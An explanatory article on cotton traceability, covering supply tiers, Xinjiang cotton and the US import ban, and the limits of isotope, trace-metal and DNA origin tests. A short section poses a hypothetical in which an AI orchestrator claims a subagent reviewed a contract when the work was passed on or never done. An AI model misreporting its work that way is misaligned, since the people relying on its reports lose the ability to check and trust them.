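# Origin tests and supplier disclosure in cotton, and what they suggest for tracing AI subagents

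## Why a brand often cannot say where its cotton grew

Cotton traceability means establishing where the cotton in a finished product grew and which companies handled it on the way. Customers, investors and customs officers ask clothing brands for this information, and some brands assure them that their products contain "no Xinjiang cotton". Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, grows roughly a quarter of the world's cotton, and several governments have accused the Chinese authorities of using forced labour there. A brand that gives this assurance has usually never done business with the farms, gins and mills that it covers. A similar difficulty has appeared in artificial intelligence, where one system can hand parts of a task to others and somebody may later need to know which of them did the work.

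### From the field to the shirt

A factory in Bangladesh sews a plain cotton T-shirt for an American brand. The shirt's supply chain has the stages that *Cotton* (2026), a market circular from the US Department of Agriculture's Foreign Agricultural Service, lists as typical: farm, gin, spinning mill, fabric mill, garment manufacturer and retailer.

The origin of cotton is clear on the farm. The farmer harvests seed cotton, which is fibre with the seeds still in it, and a gin then separates the fibre from the seed and presses it into bales. Carlson and Weaver (2022) point out in *Disentangling the Knot*, a staff paper of the US International Trade Commission, that cotton rarely crosses a border before ginning because gins normally stand close to the farms that supply them. The farm's name tends to drop out of the paperwork at the gin, and from then on the companies in the chain deal in bales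 rather than harvests. Gins take in cotton from multiple growers and sell it to the world market through traders, according to *Follow the Thread*, a 2017 Human Rights Watch report on the clothing industry.

Good labelling only delays the loss of information. American gins attach a tag with a permanent number to every bale, and the National Cotton Council's *Bale Packaging Resources and Standards* describes the number and its barcode as a way to track each bale from gin to textile mill. Because the tag is attached at the gin, an investigator would need the gin's own records to trace a bale back to a particular field.

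Cotton from different countries mixes at the spinning mill. Workers set out a group of bales, known as a laydown, and machines draw fibre from all of them together so that the yarn comes out even. Human Rights Watch notes that spinners use cotton from a variety of origins, and they choose bales for a laydown by fibre quality and consistency. CottonWorks' *U.S. Cotton Traceability*, a guide for textile companies, describes how mills can follow an American bale by its number from the gin as far as the opening line, the machinery that pulls the bales apart. After that, the number no longer identifies the fibre because the bale has been broken up and mixed with others. A careful mill may still know which bales went into which lot of yarn, but for any one spool it can give at most a list of origins and rough proportions.

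The fabric mill knits the yarn into cloth, perhaps combining yarn from several spinners, and usually dyes it too. Some of the yarn may not be pure cotton, since mills can blend lint with polyester and other fibres. The factory in Bangladesh cuts and sews the cloth. If it has no equipment for printing, embroidery or washing, it sends the shirts to a subcontractor for that work. The brand then receives a carton of shirts labelled "Made in Bangladesh", which refers only to where they were sewn.

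### Tiers and origin claims

A supplier's tier is its distance from the brand. The first tier sews the finished product, and the deep tiers are the fabric mills, spinners, gins and farms that come before it. However, when a coalition that included Human Rights Watch compared the supplier information of 23 clothing companies in 2016, it found no common understanding of what the first tier covered.

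An origin claim is a statement by a seller or supplier about where the cotton in a product grew. A brand that has a contract only with the sewing factory cannot make this claim from its own knowledge. It asks the factory, the factory asks the fabric mill, the fabric mill asks the spinner, and the spinner looks up what it bought from traders. The answer comes back through the same companies. Each can vouch only for its own purchases, and each has a commercial reason to give the answer that keeps the order. The brand sees the factory's statement but not the invoices or bale lists behind it, unless it asks for them.

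The number of companies grows quickly with each step back along the supply chain. Suppose the sewing factory buys from three fabric mills, each mill from four spinners, and each spinner from five gins. If none of these suppliers overlap, sixty gins stand behind one order, and the claim "no Xinjiang cotton" is false if even one of them sent Xinjiang bales into the yarn. Carlson and Weaver add that intermediaries often operate between the main processing steps, which makes tracing even harder. A brand cannot always be sure of its first tier either. Human Rights Watch describes a persistent problem of unauthorised subcontracting in the industry, in which factories meet their deadlines by passing work to smaller and less regulated workshops.

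### Xinjiang cotton and the American import ban

Xinjiang produced 6.165 million tonnes of cotton in 2025, or 92.8 per cent of China's 6.641 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on the National Cotton Output in 2025* (2025). The region's share in 2010 was 43 per cent. Its share of the world crop depends on which figure for China is used. In one circular, the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service puts world production in the 2025/26 season at 26.5 million tonnes and China's crop at 7.8 million, over a million more than the Chinese bureau does. Xinjiang's official output would be about 23 per cent of that world total, but if the region grew 92.8 per cent of the larger Chinese crop, its share was about 27 per cent.

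Hardly any of this cotton leaves China as raw fibre. In the 2020/21 season China exported only about 2,000 tonnes, less than 0.1 per cent of world cotton exports. It leaves in fabric and finished goods, after mills have mixed it with cotton from elsewhere. Carlson and Weaver estimated how much of the cotton at each stage came from Xinjiang in 2021:

| Stage | Xinjiang share in China | Xinjiang share in the rest of the world |
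|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 87.3% | 0% |
| Yarn | 60.8% | under 0.1% |
| Fabric | 49.0% | 0.6% |
| Clothing and household textiles | 48.7% | 5.9% |

Xinjiang's share falls in the Chinese column because of imports. China harvested 6.4 million tonnes of cotton, about 5.6 million of it in Xinjiang, and imported roughly 2.8 million tonnes more, so Xinjiang's share of the combined 9.2 million tonnes was 61 per cent. Chinese fabric mills then used about 8.5 million tonnes of domestic yarn and 2.1 million tonnes of foreign yarn, which lowers the share to about 49 per cent.

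The jump at the bottom of the other column comes from Chinese fabric. In 2021 China exported fabric containing 1.7 million tonnes of cotton, much of it to Asian countries with large clothing industries, including Bangladesh and Vietnam. Those two countries are among the five largest suppliers of cotton goods to the United States, with 12.5 and about 11.5 per cent of imports respectively in the first half of 2026 (Meyer and Dew 2026, *Cotton and Wool Outlook*). The T-shirt from Bangladesh may therefore contain Xinjiang cotton even though no Bangladeshi company bought a bale of it.

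These are national averages, and Carlson and Weaver warn against applying them to any particular firm or shipment. The calculation treats all cotton as if it went into yarn, which probably overstates the Xinjiang share, and leaves out the stocks China carries over from earlier years, which probably understates it. The China Cotton Association, an industry body, put the Xinjiang share of textile companies' cotton at 80 to 90 per cent in 2022, far above the 60.8 per cent in the table.

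The allegations of forced labour concern factories as well as fields. The US Department of Labor has found forced labour and child labour in Chinese cotton growing and in the production of yarn, fabric and garments. The Center for Global Policy, a Washington think tank, alleged that a coercive state scheme had involved more than 570,000 Uyghurs, the region's largest Muslim minority, in cotton picking, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Over 570,000 Uighurs Involved in China Cotton Coerced Labor*. In January 2026, independent experts with UN mandates expressed deep concern in a statement published as OHCHR's *China* (2026). They said that a state programme of "poverty alleviation through labour transfer" coerces Uyghurs and other minorities into jobs in Xinjiang and elsewhere, and that workers cannot refuse because they fear punishment and arbitrary detention.

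China denies all of this. Its foreign ministry has called the claims "totally groundless", according to the news report *UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations*, and the government says the transfers give poor rural residents well-paid jobs. The China Cotton Association repeated the denial in August 2026, saying that machines do more than 90 per cent of Xinjiang's cotton harvesting and that workers choose their jobs freely, as Xinhua reported in *China cotton association opposes U.S. suppression of firms over forced labor claims* (2026).

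Mechanised harvesting would leave less room for coercion in the fields because it needs fewer hand pickers. Carlson and Weaver found widely varying estimates of the mechanised share of the harvest: several were roughly 30 to 45 per cent around 2019, one was as low as 20 per cent for the south of the region, and some Chinese sources gave 70 per cent or more. The share has been rising, so the association's figure for 2026 may be right. Even if it is, the allegations about factories and labour transfers would remain unanswered.

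The United States began detaining goods from individual Xinjiang producers in 2019 and extended the measure to all cotton from the region in January 2021. Congress then passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA, *Public Law 117-78*, 2021), which took full effect in June 2022. The Act requires customs officials to presume that goods produced wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list, fall under the older US ban on products of forced labour. To rebut that presumption, the importer of record (the party legally responsible for bringing the goods into the country) must provide clear and convincing evidence, and must have followed the official guidance and answered every customs inquiry in full.

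The burden of proof therefore falls at the end of the supply chain farthest from the farm. Linklaters' *U.S. CBP Issues Comprehensive Forced Labor Enforcement Operational Guidance* reports that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) published a new 79-page guide for importers on 9 June 2026. CBP's own notice mentions appendices on the supply-chain documents the agency recommends for high-priority sectors, and the Act names cotton as one of those sectors.

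### What outsiders can check

An origin claim concerns where a material came from, but it often also raises the questions of who handled the material and how employers treated those workers. The UFLPA separates origin from treatment. It calls for guidance on the evidence that would show that Chinese goods did not come from Xinjiang, and for separate guidance on the evidence that would show that they were made without forced labour.

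One kind of check is to test the goods. In an origin test, a laboratory infers from the fibre where the cotton grew. Other laboratory methods read the plant's DNA or look for a synthetic DNA marker applied to the fibre earlier. A tester can run an origin test on a shirt bought in a shop, without relying on a supplier's word. But a result that points to a region does not indicate which mill spun the yarn or whether the pickers were free to leave.

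A supplier list is a brand's published list of the factories that make its products. It helps other people find out who handled the goods. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Labour advocates had to interview survivors and search the rubble for clothing labels to find out which brands had been buying from the factories inside. A current list from each brand would have spared them the search. But a list that ends at the sewing factory contains nothing about the fibre.

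The remaining option is for every company to record what it bought, from whom, and to whom it sold the result. Companies increasingly do this through a traceability platform, a shared database that records or infers how material moves between them. Complete records would connect the handlers to the place of origin, which neither a laboratory test nor a supplier list can do alone. The records depend on honest entries, above all at the laydown, where only the spinner can know which bales its workers opened.

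None of these checks shows how employers treated workers. Finding that out takes inspections and, more importantly, workers who can speak without fear. Human Rights Watch argues that even diligent inspectors cannot detect every abuse, because they visit a factory only periodically and briefly. Companies tend to buy tracing and labour audits as separate services. *Chinese measures highlight global supply chain due diligence complexity*, an August 2026 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, distinguishes supply-chain mapping and raw-material tracing from labour-rights assessments and social audits.

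The UFLPA presumes that goods containing Xinjiang cotton were made with forced labour. Once customs officials link a shirt to the region, they do not have to prove how anyone treated a particular worker. Evidence of where cotton grew therefore carries far more legal weight than it otherwise would. But showing that cotton grew outside Xinjiang does not rule out abuse. In 2020 the US Department of Labor identified 17 countries, including India, where cotton growers used forced labour, child labour or both.

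### The same problem with AI agents

A person who gives a task to an AI system can end up in much the same position as the brand. An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. A subagent is an AI agent that does part of a task for another agent, and it may pass some of that work on again. The delegation chain is the sequence of hand-overs from the person who set the task to the agent that did the work. Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to review a contract, and the orchestrator returns a memo and states that a subagent for legal work read every clause. The subagent may have done the reading, or it may have passed the job to a cheaper model, or the orchestrator may have written the memo without calling the subagent at all. The memo could look the same in each case.

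## Isotope tests: controlled studies of how cotton reveals where it grew

A cotton shirt, unlike the orchestrator's memo, carries physical traces of where its cotton grew. Cotton plants build their fibre from local water, air and minerals, which differ from place to place. An origin test measures these traces and compares them with a reference database of measurements from cotton of known origin. Laboratories sell such tests to brands and customs authorities, but most of the published studies behind them are small. In these studies, the method separates some origins clearly and others hardly at all.

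### How rain, rivers and heat change the fibre

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass because they have different numbers of neutrons. Stable isotopes do not decay. About 98.9 per cent of carbon atoms are carbon-12, and nearly all the rest are the heavier carbon-13. Cotton tests also measure hydrogen-2 (deuterium) and oxygen-18, the heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Heavy and light forms take part in the same reactions, but the light form usually moves and reacts a little faster. Evaporation, condensation and photosynthesis therefore change the proportions slightly, an effect called fractionation.

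*Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (Eckmann and Beussman, 2026) attributes the strong geographic patterns of hydrogen and oxygen isotopes in plants largely to the way rain removes heavy water from the air. Water molecules that contain a heavy isotope of either element condense more readily than ordinary ones, so they leave a cloud first. An air mass that has crossed a continent has already lost much of its heavy water, so the rain it drops far inland contains less.

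Water from the roots is the only source of hydrogen for cellulose, which makes up most of a cotton fibre. The hydrogen ratio in cellulose therefore stays fairly close to that of this water. But much cotton grows in dry places on river water, which may have fallen as rain or snow hundreds of kilometres away. As that water runs through open channels in the heat, the lighter molecules evaporate first, leaving the remainder heavier. Soil and leaves lose water in the same way. A field can therefore produce fibre with more heavy hydrogen in a hot year than in a mild one, even if the rain has not changed.

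Cotton takes its carbon from carbon dioxide in the air, which has much the same mix of isotopes everywhere, so differences between plants arise in the leaf. Carbon dioxide containing carbon-12 passes more easily through the leaf's pores, and the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide reacts more readily with it. When a plant is short of water, it narrows its pores, less fresh carbon dioxide enters, and the enzyme captures more of the carbon-13 it would otherwise leave. The carbon isotopes in the fibre therefore reflect growing conditions more than location.

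The differences are tiny, so laboratories report them as delta values, in parts per thousand (‰):

δ = (R_sample / R_standard − 1) × 1000

R is the ratio of heavy to light atoms. The international standard for hydrogen and oxygen represents ocean water, and the one for carbon is based on a marine fossil. A sample with the same ratio as the standard has a delta value of zero, and a negative value means the sample contains less of the heavy isotope than the standard does. The ocean-water standard has about 155.8 deuterium atoms for every million atoms of ordinary hydrogen. A cotton with a hydrogen value (δ2H) of −39.5 has about 149.6, and one at +15.2 has about 158.1. These are the lowest and highest values in the first study of cotton yarn from different countries, and they differ by fewer than nine atoms in a million.

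### From a piece of yarn to a delta value

That study was a pilot by Meier-Augenstein, Daeid and Kemp, three researchers in Scotland, published in 2011 and presented at greater length in 2012. In *Investigating the Origin of Cotton in Yarn Using Multivariate Isotope Profiles*, they describe how they obtained delta values from yarn. They first took five small pieces from different parts of each yarn, in case it was uneven.

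The next step deals with a complication in the hydrogen. Most hydrogen atoms in cellulose sit on carbon atoms and stay there. Others sit on oxygen atoms, and some of these swap places with hydrogen from the moisture in the surrounding air. A yarn stored in Dundee takes on a little Scottish hydrogen. If f is the fraction that can swap, then the laboratory measures approximately

δ_measured = (1 − f) × δ_fixed + f × δ_water

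where δ_fixed belongs to the hydrogen from the field and δ_water to the hydrogen from the air. The pilot put f at 0.027. Two pieces of the same yarn, kept in vapours 100‰ apart, would therefore give readings 2.7‰ apart.

A laboratory can remove this effect by exposing two pieces of the same cotton to two waters of known composition. This gives two equations, which it can solve for f and the fixed value. The pilot used a simpler method, keeping all samples in a sealed vessel above the same water for seven days so that whatever they absorbed was the same. The team did not correct the values, because it only wanted to compare its own samples and the correction would have been about as large as the measurement uncertainty.

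The researchers weighed about 0.2 milligrams of yarn into a silver capsule for the hydrogen and oxygen measurements, and about 0.5 milligrams into a tin capsule for carbon. They then dried the capsules under vacuum for seven days, because leftover moisture would contribute its own hydrogen and oxygen, and put them in a sealed feeder flushed with helium.

Each silver capsule drops from the feeder into a reactor at 1,425°C, where the cellulose breaks down into hydrogen gas and carbon monoxide. A column separates the two gases, and a mass spectrometer compares the heavy and light molecules in each. For carbon, a second instrument burns the sample at 1,020°C and measures the carbon dioxide. The laboratory runs reference materials with known delta values alongside the cotton to convert its readings to the international scale. In the pilot, the instrument error was about 1.0‰ for hydrogen, 0.15‰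 for oxygen and 0.16‰ for carbon.

How a study treats exchangeable hydrogen affects whether its results can be combined with others. Eckmann and Beussman, who also left it uncorrected, warn readers not to compare their hydrogen values with those of other studies. The same problem arises when a test sample is compared with a reference database, unless the database's owner prepared the reference cotton and the sample in the same way.

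### Metals as a second signal

Many laboratories also measure trace elements, mostly metals present in very small amounts. Schenk and Almirall (2010), in *Elemental Analysis of Unprocessed Cotton by LIBS, LA-ICP-MS, and µ-XRF*, attribute these elements to the plant's own structure, the nutrients it absorbed, and material from the environment that it took up or that settled on the fibre. Soil and fertiliser thus add information that rainwater does not contain, as does surface dust, although dust is presumably easier to wash off.

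The usual procedure is to dissolve the cotton in hot acid and measure the metals in the solution. A cheaper alternative, laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy, vaporises a speck of cotton with a laser and identifies the elements from the light given off. *Elemental analysis of cotton by laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy* reported in 2010 that this method assigned more than 97 per cent of American samples to the right region of the country and more than 81 per cent to the right state. The samples were raw cotton that no mill had washed or dyed. The lower accuracy for states would be expected if neighbouring states share soils and weather.

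### What the controlled studies found

The Scottish pilot used undyed yarn of stated origin from a British supplier. Its text mentions two Egyptian samples, but its table of results contains three, along with two from Argentina and one each from Turkey and Uzbekistan. The averages, in parts per thousand, were as follows:

| Batch | Hydrogen (δ2H) | Oxygen (δ18O) | Carbon (δ13C) |
|---|---|---|---|
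| Uzbekistan | −39.5 | 29.03 | −22.87 |
| Argentina, first batch | −23.4 | 29.14 | −23.43 |
| Argentina, second batch | −25.3 | 28.75 | −23.03 |
| Turkey | −25.0 | 29.38 | −24.02 |
| Egypt, first batch | +11.8 | 33.24 | −23.88 |
| Egypt, second batch | −8.2 | 31.65 | −23.05 |
| Egypt, third batch | +15.2 | 33.83 | −24.05 |

The Uzbek yarn differs clearly from all the others in hydrogen, and the Egyptian yarns are well separated from the rest in both hydrogen and oxygen. But in hydrogen, the Turkish yarn is only 0.3‰ from the closer Argentine yarn, despite coming from a different continent, while the three Egyptian batches span 23.4‰. Principal component analysis placed the Turkish and Argentine yarns in separate groups, but hierarchical cluster analysis linked them. Carbon did not help separate the samples.

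Meier-Augenstein and colleagues also compared each cotton with the rain and snow of its country. The Uzbek yarn was 14.5‰ heavier in hydrogen than the midpoint for Uzbek precipitation. The same subtraction gives about 10‰ for Argentina and 17‰ for Turkey, but 17.8‰, 37.8‰ and 41.2‰ for the three Egyptian batches. The researchers suggest that the two heaviest batches grew in hot conditions, when irrigation channels lost a lot of water to evaporation. That fits the theory, but they inferred the weather from the isotopes and had no field records to check this against. They asked for a much larger set of samples before anyone drew forensic conclusions.

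Two of the three then joined colleagues in Florida for a larger study, published in 2014. It covered 17 raw cotton samples from the United States and 15 from other countries, and this time the team used two waters to correct for exchangeable hydrogen. The exchangeable fraction was 0.046, close to the 0.05 they expected. Cluster analysis put 15 of the 17 American samples into one group, which is encouraging for a buyer who wants to confirm that cotton is American. However, cluster analysis groups existing samples by similarity, and a buyer needs to know how often the method would be wrong about a new one.

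Tohi's later master's thesis at the University of Otago in New Zealand, *Exploration of the techniques and applications of δ2H, δ18O and δ13C stable isotope analysis* (2020), examined raw cotton from a wider area, covering 22 countries, and found significant differences between the countries. These are differences in averages, so many individual bales from two countries can have overlapping isotope values even when the countries' averages clearly differ.

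Ziegler, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing the origin of cotton*, took the further step of publishing hit rates for samples that their model had not seen. The study, by WWF Germany and a Scottish university laboratory, started with 55 raw cottons from 11 countries, supplied by the Bremen Cotton Exchange. The researchers measured hydrogen, carbon and 11 metals, and settled on five variables: hydrogen and carbon isotopes, strontium, manganese and zinc. Manganese turned out to be characteristic of Chinese cotton, and strontium of Turkish and Uzbek cotton. They then repeatedly split the samples at random, using 40 to train the model and 10 to test it. The model gave each test sample the country of the reference samples that it most resembled. Over ten rounds it was right 72 per cent of the time, with large differences between countries:

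| Country | Share of samples | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 12% | 100% |
| Israel | 13% | 77% |
| India | 31% | 75% |
| China | 12% | 66% |
| United States | 23% | 61% |
| Turkey | 9% | 44% |

The model therefore missed a third of the Chinese cotton. But only six of the 50 samples (12 per cent) were Chinese, so a single unusual bale could change that figure a lot. The researchers also chose the five variables because that combination gave the best output, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. But a database with hundreds of samples per country should do better than one with six. The table doesn't show how often the model mistook cotton from elsewhere for Chinese, which an importer accused of using Xinjiang cotton would also want to know.

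Commercial laboratories report much higher accuracy but fewer details. Oritain, a New Zealand company that sells origin tests, took part in a blind trial with American cotton before the industry body COTTON USA signed a partnership with it. The samples came from Arkansas, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Tennessee, and Oritain identified them with "100% accuracy", according to Textile Value Chain's *Industry first* (2019). The announcement does not give the number of samples. If there were 20 and Oritain made no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The announcement also does not mention any foreign cotton among the samples, so it does not show how often the test would wrongly accept foreign cotton as American.

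### One garment, several answers

The studies so far used raw cotton or plain yarn, whereas a brand usually has a finished garment. Eckmann and Beussman, two chemists at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, tested three undershirts, two towels, two gauze pads and a bolt of bleached cotton twill, with 12 readings for each. They wanted to know whether an investigator could match a white fibre from a crime scene to a particular shirt. Average carbon values ran from −27.2 to −24.1, oxygen from about 22 to 33.8 and hydrogen from about −65 to −12. Each of the eight fabrics differed from every other in at least one of the three values.

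The researchers showed that fabrics differ, but they did not test origin. They did not know where the cotton had grown, and they had no reference samples from any growing region. An origin test needs such differences, but finding them is much easier than naming the place that caused them.

In another experiment, three shirts from one package had nearly identical oxygen values: 24.6, 24.7 and 24.7. The researchers presume that the shirts contained cotton from the same source. But a spinning mill that blends many bales evenly would also produce uniform shirts, so uniformity cannot show that the cotton came from one place.

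In one shirt, the cloth had an oxygen value of 30.3 and the sewing thread 11.3, a gap several times wider than the one between Egyptian and Uzbek yarn in the Scottish pilot. The thread may have contained different cotton, or it may have been partly or wholly synthetic, as sewing thread often is. In another shirt, the back panel had a different carbon value from the front and sleeves, perhaps because the factory cut it from another bolt of cloth. An origin test on a garment therefore covers only the part that the laboratory sampled. A tester who wants to check the whole shirt has to sample each panel separately and leave out the stitching.

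### A blend that passes for another country

Blending is a harder problem because the cottons are mixed within the yarn and can't be cut apart. When a mill mixes two cottons, the yarn's delta value is the weighted average of theirs. The pilot's figures show how this average can mislead.

Suppose a spinner mixes the Uzbek cotton, at −39.5 for hydrogen, with the third Egyptian batch, at +15.2. If x is the Uzbek share, the blend matches the Turkish yarn when

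−39.5x + 15.2(1 − x) = −25.0

which gives x = 0.735. A yarn of 73.5 per cent Uzbek and 26.5 per cent Egyptian cotton would have exactly the hydrogen value of the Turkish batch without containing any Turkish cotton.

Oxygen provides a second check. The blend's oxygen value would be 0.735 × 29.03 + 0.265 × 33.83, or about 30.30‰, compared with 29.38‰ for the Turkish yarn. The gap of 0.92‰ is six times the instrument error, so a laboratory could tell this blend from this Turkish batch. But the buyer claims only that the yarn is Turkish, so the test's usefulness depends on how much Turkish cotton varies from batch to batch, and the pilot had only one Turkish batch. Its two Argentine batches differed by 0.39‰ in oxygen and its three Egyptian batches by up to 2.18‰. The test would detect the blend if Turkish cotton varies as little as the Argentine, but could miss it if Turkish cotton varies as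 much as the Egyptian.

Adding a third cotton closes the oxygen gap too. A mixture of 60 per cent cotton from the second Argentine batch, 29 per cent Uzbek and 11 per cent Egyptian matches the Turkish yarn in both hydrogen (−25.0) and oxygen (29.4). Only carbon still differs, by about 0.9‰, which is less than the 1.0‰ range among the Egyptian batches alone. A mill could produce such a mixture in an ordinary laydown without intending to deceive anyone.

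Trace elements help because a blend that matches on three isotopes is unlikely to match on ten metals as well. But they are little help in detecting small additions. If a mill adds 10 per cent of a cotton with a hydrogen value of −39.5‰ to one at −25.0‰, the value moves by less than 1.5‰, roughly the difference between two pieces of the same yarn. The American import ban would still apply if that 10 per cent came from Xinjiang.

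Frew (2022), a patent application by an Oritain founder who invented one commercial method, states that the process "works well for raw or single-origin samples" but acknowledges difficulties with blends. Its solution applies to synthetic fibres, which a laboratory can dissolve and rinse away. It cannot separate cottons of different origins, such as Uzbek and Turkish, because no solvent dissolves one and leaves the other.

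### Polyester, bleach and dye

Synthetic fibres distort the measurements badly if the laboratory leaves them in. Frew measured cotton on its own, then blended with a synthetic fibre, then after chemical removal of that fibre. Each cell gives the hydrogen value followed by the oxygen value:

| Added fibre | Cotton alone | Blend | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyester, 50% | −42.9 / 22.8 | −46.8 / 15.9 | −43.2 / 22.5 |
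| Nylon, 50% | −39.3 / 23.5 | −105.5 / −2.2 | −43.5 / 23.1 |
| Elastane, 20% | −43.4 / 23.5 | −118.2 / 20.9 | −38.3 / 23.0 |

Removing the synthetic fiber brings the cotton's isotope values most of the way back. The application describes the treated cotton as indistinguishable from the original, within the uncertainty of measurement, which is fair for polyester. For nylon and elastane, the hydrogen value ends up 4‰ to 5‰ from the original. That shift would be too small to confuse Egyptian cotton with Uzbek, but it is larger than the whole difference between the Turkish and Argentine yarns.

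Bleaching could also alter the isotope record, because mills treat cotton with chemicals in hot water, which brings hydrogen from wherever the mill stands. Hydrogen on the cellulose's oxygen atoms swaps with hydrogen in the water, but the laboratory allows for this. Hydrogen on the carbon atoms should preserve the record of the field. *The effect of processing medium on the 2H/1H of carbon-bound hydrogen* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether bleaching changes it, using plant material and waters whose hydrogen isotope values differed by 273‰, far more than those of natural waters in cotton regions. Some hydrogen from the bleaching solution did end up in the purified cellulose. The change was small with ordinary water but could be significant after prolonged bleaching. The experiment concerned a laboratory method for purifying cellulose from plants, which uses acidified sodium chlorite.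 Mills commonly bleach cotton with hydrogen peroxide instead, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Dyes add their own atoms to cotton, which can change its isotope values. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Dyeing Behavior of Blended Yarns Based on Stable Isotope Technology* that reactive dyes, which bond chemically to the fibre, shifted oxygen isotope values within a range of about 1‰. That is slightly more than the 0.92‰ difference between the Uzbek-Egyptian blend and Turkish yarn.

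Eurofins, an international testing company, maintains in *How Isotopic Testing Verifies the Origin of Cotton* (2026) that isotope signatures "generally remain detectable" in processed and dyed cotton. Tohi offers some independent support, having put American cotton through different manufacturing processes and concluded that it could still be traced to its origin. Whether processing matters depends on which two origins a buyer needs to tell apart. A shift of 1‰ is small next to the oxygen difference between Egyptian and Uzbek yarn, which was at least 2.6‰ in the pilot, but large next to the difference between Turkish and Argentine yarn, which was at most 0.6‰.

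Researchers have not settled the question. Eckmann and Beussman cite a 2026 review by Jin, Shi and Wang in the *Journal of Natural Fibers*, which discusses the environment, the plant itself and industrial processing as sources of isotope differences in fibres. They call for new experiments on dyes, other cloth treatments and cotton-polyester blends.

### Harvests, borders and private databases

A reference database goes out of date as growing conditions change. If last year was hot in Egypt and this year is mild, this year's Egyptian cotton may fall outside the range the laboratory has on file. Ziegler and colleagues named seasonal variation as a main reason to collect more samples. Oritain's *Our Science* describes its databases as very stable over time and reports checks on new samples from each harvest for most of its origins. Where Oritain cannot collect every year, it relies on models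 of climate and geochemistry. Eurofins says it continually updates its library to reflect current growing cycles. Either approach could work, but an outsider would need to know how much the values change between harvests to judge, and neither company's account includes those figures.

Xinjiang cotton is particularly hard to trace because independent researchers have limited access to the region and its neighbours resemble it. Like much of the cotton in Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, it grows deep inside Asia, in a dry climate, on rivers fed by mountain snow and ice. Isotope theory would therefore predict similar hydrogen and oxygen values on both sides of the border. The WWF study's perfect score for Uzbek cotton suggests that metals can help to separate Uzbekistan from China, but the evidence is weak because the study had only about six samples from each country. If a brand's claim concerns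 Xinjiang specifically, a laboratory also has to distinguish it from the rest of China, which a model trained on whole countries cannot do.

A large database could resolve many of these doubts, but the largest ones are private. Oritain says its database covers all the core cotton-producing countries and includes samples from the high-risk origins named in regulations. The company also keeps its statistical models private. Frew describes roughly how such models work. The laboratory usually applies about eight of them, including discriminant analysis, random forests and neural networks, to compare the sample with authenticated cotton. The application's only worked example is confusing. Of three samples sold as American, it counts two as consistent with that claim because they "fall within the Australian cluster".

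Oritain responds to the charge of secrecy by saying that its science comes from peer-reviewed forensic work, that outsiders have reviewed its methods, and that its laboratories are accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation is good evidence that a laboratory measures carefully and keeps samples in order. It does less to reassure a supplier who disputes a result, because the dispute will usually be about where Oritain drew the line between two regions, and the supplier cannot see the data used to draw it.

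The natural remedy is a second opinion from a competitor, but competitors are becoming scarcer. Oritain (2025) announced the phased acquisition of three European laboratories: Agroisolab in Germany, Imprint Analytics in Austria, which specialises in cotton among other products, and Advanced Isotopic Analysis in France. A brand that splits a sample between Oritain in Dunedin and Imprint Analytics may now get both results from the same company.

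Public research continues, much of it in China. *Research progress in geographic origin traceability technology for cotton fibers* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a review from a state fibre-testing institute in Qingdao, recommends building a larger origin database and measuring isotopes of more elements. *Machine learning improve the discrimination of raw cotton from different countries* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used mineral elements to distinguish cotton by country. The research team included staff of Qingdao Customs and Xinjiang's fibre quality monitoring centre, so Chinese authorities have an interest in the same technique.

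### What "consistent with" means

Laboratories describe their results more carefully than some of their customers do. Eurofins explains that its test needs a stated claim to check, such as "grown in India", and that the result is consistent with the claim, inconsistent with it or inconclusive. The test does not identify an unknown origin. Oritain goes further in its marketing, promising "the source of truth".

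The wording is cautious because the test can rule out an origin more reliably than it can confirm one. If a sample's values lie far outside anything recorded for Turkey, at least some of the cotton is probably not Turkish. Cotton with values inside the Turkish range may be Turkish, but it may also come from somewhere with similar values, or be a blend whose average falls within that range.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that four in five claims of Turkish cotton are true, that 95 per cent of genuine Turkish samples pass the test, and that 30 per cent of false ones also pass. A pass then raises the probability that the claim is true from 80 to about 93 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 22 per cent. The failure is much more informative, but more than one in five suppliers whose samples fail would still be telling the truth. To replace the invented pass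 rates with real ones, a laboratory would have to publish both rates from a blind trial that included blends, dyed fabric and cotton from neighbouring regions.

The US Cotton Trust Protocol, a sustainability programme for American cotton, has Oritain test yarn and fabric from randomly selected members. Its president, Gary Adams, told The Sustainability Alliance that the tests should "help inform and support" declarations of US origin, as a complement to the programme's digital records.

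## DNA tests and DNA tags for cotton

Laboratories can test cotton for DNA as well as for isotopes and metals. There are two kinds of DNA test, which news reports often confuse. Genotyping reads the cotton plant's own DNA to identify its species or variety. The other kind looks for a DNA tag, which is synthetic DNA sprayed onto the fibre, usually at the gin, so that a laboratory can recognise it later. Applied DNA Sciences, an American company that features in much of this work, has developed both.

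### Reading the plant's own DNA

Most cotton on the market belongs to one of two species. Upland cotton (*Gossypium hirsutum*) is the ordinary kind, while *Gossypium barbadense* has longer, finer and stronger fibres and includes the premium Egyptian and Pima cottons. Celikbag (2009) found that standard fibre measurements easily distinguish the two in raw cotton. DNA helps once a mill has spun, woven and finished the fibre, which makes the species harder to tell apart.

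A mature cotton fibre is a single dead cell with little DNA left. Liang and So's 2014 US patent, *Methods for genetic analysis of textiles made of Gossypium barbadense*, therefore uses chloroplast DNA, which plant cells hold in many copies. The laboratory extracts the DNA, copies a stretch whose length differs between the two species, and measures the copies. A companion patent, *Methods for Genotyping Mature Cotton Fibers and Textiles*, covers a similar test to distinguish varieties within one species.

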